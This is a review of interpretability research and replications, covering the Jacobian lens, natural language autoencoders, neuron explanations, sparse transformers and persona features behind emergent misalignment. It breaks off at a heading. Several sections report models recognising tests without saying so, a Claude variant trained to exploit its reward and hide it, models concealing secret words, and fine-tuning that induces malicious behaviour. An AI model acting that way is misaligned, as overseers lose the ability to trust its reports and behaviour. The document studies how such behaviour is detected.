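The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compute a matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

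The derivative is the Jacobian, which relates small changes in the layer-$\ell$ activation at token $t$ to changes in the final-layer activation at token $t'$. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$, the model's own map from final activations to vocabulary scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

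Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Imagine a model whose activations have two numbers and whose vocabulary has two words. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "Texas" and the second the score for "Austin". Two prompts give these derivatives and this average:

$$J^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.7 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

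In both prompts, raising the second number at the middle layer raises the score for "Texas". Raising the first number raises the score for "Austin" in one prompt and lowers it in the other, so the two effects cancel out. Ignoring the rescaling, the lens gives "Texas" a score of $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ and "Austin" a score of 0 for the activation $(2, 3)$. The logit lens, which leaves out $J$, would treat the two numbers as final scores and return "Austin".

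The basic lens can only return concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Its output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers.

### Three claims about the lens

Gurnee and colleagues first claim that the lens works. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test of such swaps, the new word was among the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials. They acknowledge that some connection between the lens and the model's answers is built in, because they defined the lens by its effects on words. Readouts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer are better evidence. For example, when they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting,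 the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

They also claim that the lens reveals a shared working memory, a small store that many parts of the model write to and read from. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few lens directions. Only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector lies in the J-space. Yet swapping that part put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. The 5% fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

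This experiment is less decisive than it looks because it measures the model's output, and the lens picks out directions that affect that output. Tests of reasoning are more informative. In multi-step arithmetic, the lens found the intermediate values in successive bands of layers, in the order a model would need them. Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, found this especially convincing, partly because concept directions obtained without the lens worked in the same bands.

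The third claim is that this store resembles a global workspace. According to a neuroscience theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a common space that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works similarly, because it has a small capacity and the model can report, partly control and reason with its contents. They also note that, unlike the brain, a transformer has no clearly separate input processors and passes information through once instead of circulating it. They don't know whether anything in the model matches "ignition", the sudden entry of content into the brain's workspace. They take no position on subjective experience.

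One can accept the first two claims and reject the third. Nanda accepts that the lens works and that a working memory exists. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, and offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia had an advance draft of the paper and repeated its core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted their lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens.

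| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Comparing layers to find where the workspace starts and ends | Similar bands of layers, less cleanly separated |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but counted as replicated |
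| Multi-step recall | Ambiguous |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for associations deserves less weight than the label "replicated" suggests. The dataset accepted only one correct word for each item, and Nanda and his colleagues counted the test as a success after inspecting examples and finding relevant words ranked much higher. They may well be right, but they decided this after seeing the data. Testing on a new dataset that accepts several words for each item would settle the question.

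The multi-step recall test uses prompts like "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". If the model first works out France and then Paris, replacing "France" with another country halfway through the computation should change the answer. In Qwen it did, but only weakly, and replacing "Paris" directly always worked at least as well. This would be expected if the model had no separate step for France and merely combined a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the country clearly worked better than swapping the capital, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy, with too many pairs as closely related as France and Paris. Prompts whose intermediate step isn't closely related to the answer would be a better test.

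Nanda and his co-workers say the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from their own mistakes or from Qwen's weaker abilities. The poetry result fits the earlier evidence that planning at the line break depends on the model family, since Maar and colleagues found no pronounced effect there in Qwen3 32B. A lens cannot find a rhyme in advance if Qwen has not stored one. For the same reason, anyone who repeats the arithmetic test should report how often the model solves the problems without writing out its steps.

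The team also reported a new finding, that on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of verse, the lens returned whole Chinese phrases from Qwen's vocabulary meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Steering against the directions for these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls this preliminary. The team chose prompts on which the phrases were prominent, steering at any single position had no effect, and removing the directions had little effect.

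### A failed attempt on GPT-2

A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) by measuring how highly each lens ranked the token the model itself would predict next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer the two practically tied, at ranks 221 and 220. The code passed sensible checks. Replacing $J$ with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help.

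However, a lens can be good at finding intermediate concepts without predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues criticise another method, the tuned lens, because it tends to predict the final output and miss the intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives an example from Qwen3.6-27B. Over a distance of 39 layers, the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's final top token only 2% of the time, yet it recovered "Italy" from a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot.

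The GPT-2 test also covered tokens up to five places ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens there too. This is harder to dismiss, because averaging over later positions is supposed to be the Jacobian lens's main advantage. But GPT-2 is small, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it. The result is a reason not to expect the Jacobian lens to do better on every model, but it doesn't affect the claims about Claude.

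In the same attempt, the lens appeared to score better at seven of 11 layers after the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$. But over 60 prompts it returned only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by returning them, and replicators should read the words it returns as well as its scores.

### Models that loop

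The brain's workspace is thought to depend on circulating signals, but an ordinary transformer has no such loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid) therefore tested Ouro, which runs all 48 of its layers four times, and Huginn, which runs a core of four layers 16 times. It fitted lenses to individual loops and found concepts in both models that could be read and steered.

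The two models differed in how researchers could change those concepts. Ouro rebuilds its content in every loop, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining loops or the original concept returns. In Huginn, an intervention has an effect only within about two repetitions. The researchers could get Huginn to put a concept it had computed itself into words in 98% of cases, but in 97 attempts it never reported one they had injected. The ability to steer with a concept and the ability to get a report of it are evidently separate, so a replicator who tests only one cannot assume the other.

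Some results depended on details of the analysis. In one experiment, removing ten directions had an effect, but removing one did not. Two findings based on a list of the top eight words disappeared when Wang and Reid used the original paper's more careful method of counting active concepts. The study extends the lens to a new type of model, but loops in a transformer are still very different from the circuits in the theory about the brain.

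### What the lens favours

An average of many derivatives need not resemble any one of them, so it is not obvious what the lens picks out. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that its response to a direction $v$ of length 1 is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\; \rho_\tau(v)\; \rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how constant the effect is across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In the two-number example, the first number has a large effect ($a = 1$), but the effect reverses direction between prompts and cancels out, so $\rho_c = 0$ and the lens gives it no weight. The second has a smaller average effect ($a = 0.7$) in the same direction in both prompts,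 so $\rho_c = 1$.

The lens should therefore pick up slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, more readily than quickly changing information, such as the type of the current word. It should also tend to miss concepts whose effect depends heavily on context. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed predictions of this kind in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

The formula does not include the share of variance that a direction explains, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that this share can be arbitrarily small or large. The 6–7% figure is therefore not evidence by itself that the J-space is special. A shared working memory would presumably have consistent effects across contexts, so the lens is a reasonable tool for finding one, but other things can have consistent effects too. Ostrow and colleagues are agnostic about the global workspace. Evidence for a working memory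 has to come from experiments that change an intermediate concept and test whether the answer changes, and those gave mixed results in Qwen.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The lens is limited to single tokens, whereas an NLA can write whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ takes the place of one token, and it writes a description $z$. It never sees the original text. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$. The verbalizer's reward is essentially

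$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

and the reconstructor learns at the same time to make better estimates. Accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

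The verbalizer receives a high reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its description, even if the description is false. For example, suppose it describes an activation from the Dallas prompt as "a question about the capital of Texas". It would receive the same reward for writing "Kansas" instead of "Texas" if the reconstructor had learned to treat "Kansas" as a sign of Texas.

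Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Anthropic first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Some of the plausibility of an NLA's descriptions may therefore come from Claude rather than from the activations.

### Anthropic's own validations and limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions match something that affects the model. An NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit when describing the activation at the end of the line about the carrot. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, with some odd phrasing. Since the edited text contained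 these words, the steering may simply have made the model more likely to produce them.

Another test avoids this problem. When a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, Opus gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the resulting difference vector made odd answers more common, and worked better than steering with a random vector. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders would struggle to reproduce it and would find its explanation even harder to reproduce.

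The most consequential claim is that NLAs can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. On ten of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Steering towards or away from this recognition changed the flagging rate as expected, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique, accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, which leaves open whether the NLA's sentences describe that state correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rate only for comparisons, because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

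They also gave an NLA to an AI agent that was investigating a version of Claude trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it did so. The agent could find the cause without access to the training data, which agents with SAEs did not do reliably. But the explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention these flaws, so the choice of layer matters here too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain false statements. For Opus 4.6, a judge model found support in the text for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. They recommend reading for themes and trusting claims that recur over several tokens. They also warn that the verbalizer might infer things that the activation does not contain. The judge model checked claims against the text, but nobody can check claims about the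 model's thoughts this way.

### Training an autoencoder on false descriptions

An outside team tested how much NLAs depend on Claude's initial summaries. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. For one NLA, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement about the text was false.

| | Normal start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
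| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a description is true. Reinforcement learning also made the normally trained NLA's statements less plausible.

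Training removed some nonsense. When the team added a sentence about destroying Carthage to all of Claude's summaries, it disappeared from the NLA's descriptions in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. False statements that vary with the text can still help reconstruct the activation. Claude's "false" summaries also usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that word, explained 67% of the variance, so a few true words may account for much of the reconstruction.

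The team used one small model and less data than Anthropic, and their normally trained NLA produced much less truthful descriptions than the one for Opus 4.6. The experiment shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from false descriptions, but it doesn't measure how often Anthropic's descriptions are false.

### Invented names

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released and trained their own for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. The descriptions were informative enough that a judge model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates in 96–99% of cases. But the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in the released NLAs' descriptions and 78–84% of those in the new NLAs' descriptions.

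One passage gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The NLA's description correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but the three names in it, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong.

An unsupported claim may still be true, however. Lek and colleagues compare claims with the text, so they would also count a claim as unsupported if it correctly described a thought that the text does not express. This cannot explain the invented names, but their percentages are not error rates for claims about what a model is thinking.

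They also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic found that the rate stayed roughly flat in its Claude NLAs. The difference could come from the models, the training or the judges. Neither group found that longer training with this reward made unsupported claims less common.

Another outside experiment, on Qwen 3.6 27B, suggests why. About 90% of the specific details in the descriptions had no support in the text. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same type reduced explained variance by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style reduced it by only 0.07. So the reconstructor was relying on details that were mostly wrong. An invented name can still carry information if the verbalizer tends to use it for a particular sort of activation. Anthropic tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing, reordering and translating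 descriptions, and found little sign of any. But a paraphrase normally keeps the names, so those tests could easily miss such a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the underlying problem as text that identifies an activation without describing it. It cites Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's reconstructor picked the right activation out of 1,000 from its description 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked. Simple linear classifiers were better at recognising what the activations contained.

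Changing the reward can make an NLA's descriptions more accurate. On Qwen 3.6 27B, rewarding names and numbers that occur in the source raised their share from 12% to 42% without harming reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during the last 50 training steps, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Because descriptions can become more accurate by containing less information, replicators should measure both accuracy and usefulness.

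### Whether the descriptions reveal unstated reasoning

An auditor can read the text, so even an accurate summary of it would be of little use. Bazzani, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Mossing, an Anthropic employee, therefore looked for information that Qwen3-8B could not report itself. They asked it to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text. The verbalizer wrote those descriptions from the activations alone, so the information must have been in them.

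Other abilities did not improve as much. After about 100 training steps, the NLAs stopped getting better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. As training continued, reconstruction improved, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for showing plausible methods in mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the reward favours details that help to rebuild the activation over those an auditor needs.

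An outside test on mathematics was more discouraging. The researchers gave open-weight models about 900 school competition problems, told them to answer immediately, and used Anthropic's released NLAs to describe the activation just before the answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For these 45, 84% of the descriptions mentioned the answer, but only 42% singled it out and 16% contained anything like a chain of reasoning. Only one description for the 78 wrong answers contained such a chain.

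Even a good chain of reasoning in a description might be invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw the problems but not the activations, wrote ten imitation descriptions for each problem, and the best of the ten allowed the activation to be reconstructed as accurately as the real description did. A verbalizer could likewise recover the problem from the activation and make up a solution. When the researchers changed only one number in a problem, the NLAs' reconstruction errors were larger than the differences between the versions' activations, so these NLAs are too imprecise to be reliable about such details. The models also may not have worked out an answer by the layer that the NLAs read, or may have done little reasoning at all.

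NLAs do better when the hidden information is a single persistent concept. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Checking a description against a known secret word is also a better test than judging whether it tells a plausible story about a model's thoughts, because anyone can see whether the description is right.

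### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens shows concepts that are not in the text | Extended | Outsiders found such concepts in Qwen 3.6 27B and, after changing how they fitted the lens, in two looped models |
| It works better than the logit lens | Not recovered | It did worse on GPT-2, but on small models and mostly by a measure that does not suit its purpose |
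| It reveals a shared working memory | Reproduced in part | Swaps across languages worked in Qwen, but multi-step recall was ambiguous, and poetry and arithmetic failed |
| That memory resembles a global workspace | Reproduced in part | Outsiders found some of the same functions, but not the brain-like mechanisms, which Anthropic does not claim either |
| NLA descriptions contain information about the activation | Reproduced | A judge model could identify the text's continuation from NLAs that outsiders had trained |
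| Many of their specific claims are false | Reproduced | Outsiders found mostly unsupported claims in every NLA they tested, including invented names |
| The rate of false claims stays flat during training | Not recovered | It rose in three open-weight models, which cannot settle what happens in Claude |
| NLAs reveal what a model represents but does not say | Reproduced in part | They recovered secret words, but seldom a coherent solution to a mathematics problem |
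| Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so | Untested | Outsiders have neither its activations nor the NLA trained on them |

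## Testing results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published results on both closed and open models, whereas Anthropic's findings mostly concern its closed Claude models. With the open models, outsiders could examine the same neurons and weights that the laboratory had studied.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

In 2023, three years before natural language autoencoders, OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues). In it, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters.

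*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), an outside study of the prompts used in OpenAI's method for explaining neurons, describes the method's first steps. OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the five that activated a neuron most, with the activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In its announcement, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It also cautioned that the explanations describe only the text that activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

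In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. They ran GPT-2 XL on sentences containing words that fitted each explanation and sentences containing words that activated the neuron. The neuron was active for 64% of the words that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. In one case, GPT-4's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron responded to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

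A high score can hide such errors because a particular word seldom turns up in five random excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that includes "2001" as well. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the mistake is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

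Their test was stricter than OpenAI's claim, because they counted any activation above zero and OpenAI claimed only to explain strong ones. Weak activations may account for some of the low recall, but they cannot account for the lack of activation on "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help to find neurons that affect the output. They used activation patching on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen using their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by measuring which words activated them had far more effect, so the explanations had missed useful neurons. This does not contradict OpenAI, which had made no claim about neurons' effects on the output.

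Automated explanation has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its open-source code would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Researchers now routinely label SAE features this way, although Heap and colleagues found that the usual explanation scores can be as high for a random network as for a trained one. Some newer methods test an explanation by its effect on the model's predictions, and one of the first models tested this way was also OpenAI's.

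### Rebuilding OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, which makes circuits hard to separate. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which most weights are exactly zero. To find the circuit for a narrow task, they removed as many nodes as they could while the model still did the task. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance.

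Outside researchers have rebuilt these models. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Drori (2026) trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

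Drori then tested whether the circuits reflect what the full model does. In one nonsense task, the correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was "when", and for a male name it was "is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed this task with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore produce a behaviour that the full model does not have.

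Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by reversing the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was evidently not just reversing the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits were doing just that, and they almost always failed on those prompts.

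Gao and colleagues' removal test does not settle this, because the full model may need a node for a different job than the circuit does. Drori found several such nodes. However, Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task.

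Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights, including those of OpenAI's own sparse model. A language model wrote a short program to predict at which tokens a weight matters. The researchers then removed the weight everywhere else and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

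where $\text{CE}_0$ is the model's normal prediction error, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the error with the weight present only where the program says it matters. A good program has a recovery near 1, and its opposite has a recovery near 0. To pass, a program also had to select no more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Weights explained on the original text | Weights explained reliably on new text |
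|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's model was trained on Python code and Pythia on general text, so sparsity may not be the only reason for the gap between them. Drori's two models are a fairer comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one still did much better. Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable explanation of this kind.

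For *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), a third group trained its own sparse models using OpenAI's rule, with three random seeds at each sparsity level. Outside interest in such models exceeds their practical use at large companies. Gao's team wrote in a forum post that they are extremely expensive to train and that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly.

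### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it malicious on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer and measured how much each feature's average activation rose after harmful fine-tuning:

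$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

OpenAI's researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The most effective, ranked tenth by rise in activation, responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned versions behave better. The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It was noticeable even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their behavioural test found nothing wrong.

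OpenAI's researchers argue that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens the villainous ones because those characters make the bad answers more likely. They note that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

Arditi and Chen (2025) had started similar work in Anthropic's fellowship programme before they learned of OpenAI's. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports features for evil personas, manipulation and sarcasm in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that became more active after training on bad medical advice. Removing ten of them from one layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. To the researchers' surprise, the features also became considerably more active after training on good medical advice. An increase is therefore weak evidence of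 misalignment unless researchers compare it with the effect of harmless training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. After harmful fine-tuning, 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and dataset. About a fifth of the roughly 30 features they selected per model could induce misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned (149 of 240). These answers were all to the same eight questions, so the figure could change considerably with other questions.

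They also steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from those that had risen most. Steering with the random features produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features. Choosing features by their meaning therefore helps, although most of the chosen features still had little effect. The comparison covers three models, not including Gemma 3 27B, the source of the 62% result.

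Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four effective Llama features. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, so this overlap is limited evidence of independent replication. The Gemma results are more informative on this point because Google DeepMind trained those SAEs.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported in December 2025 that harmful fine-tuning also weakens features associated with GPT-4o's normal role as an assistant. Restoring the most affected feature reduced the rate of misaligned answers to below 1%. Vetter and colleagues found the same pattern in open models. Features for refusals and the assistant's identity weakened, and strengthening such features reduced misalignment.

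It is less clear where the persona features come from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Fine-tuning on text that activates a persona feature is evidently not enough to make a model adopt the persona.

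*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training. Nadaf compared Qwen2.5 14B's activations on identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and extracted a small set of directions from the difference. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that harmful training uses something already in the model. But blocking the directions also stopped Qwen from learning the bad advice, so the experiment did not separate the broad misbehaviour from the narrow behaviour the model was trained on.

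Studies using other methods also find that such directions matter, but they disagree on how. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in four model families, subtracting a direction from a misaligned model worked well, while adding it to a normal model did little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports the reverse for a crosscoder feature. A replicator who only adds or only subtracts could therefore miss the effect.

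Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They found that fine-tuned models' answers were more evil when the questions resembled the training data. The rank correlation between a question's distance from that data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73, compared with an average of −0.08 across four models that were simply told to be evil. They concluded that fine-tuning does not just switch on a general evil persona.

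Individual results varied widely around the average, however. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). Wang and colleagues had also found that different datasets activate different mixtures of persona features. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single all-or-nothing switch, but persona features could still cause the misbehaviour and be more active on familiar kinds of questions.

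### DeepMind's multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Google DeepMind's best-known circuit in a large closed model concerns a humbler skill. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to writing its letter. They calculated how much the output $f$ of each attention head or MLP directly changed the scores for A, B, C and D:

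$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U f$$

Here $W_U$ converts activations into scores, and RMS is the size of the final activation, which the model divides by. They subtracted the average over the four letters, so a component got credit only for favouring the correct letter.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads and one MLP each, or 5,200 components. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. They included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. These heads seemed to find the letter partly by its position in the list, as the "Nth item". This explanation only partly predicted what the heads did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters. Patching also showed that some components had a much smaller total effect than direct effect, and the researchers could not establish why.

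Google has not released Chinchilla's weights, so the claim about these heads remains untested. Looking for similar heads in an open model first requires a model that can do the task. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the large model. It also failed a simpler test that required no factual knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given token. For models that pass, the most informative experiment to repeat would be the one with randomised letters, because DeepMind's own explanation began to fail there. Xu's results on other tasks suggest that the heads may be in different places or that their functions may be split differently.

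### DeepMind's tools and researchers on open weights

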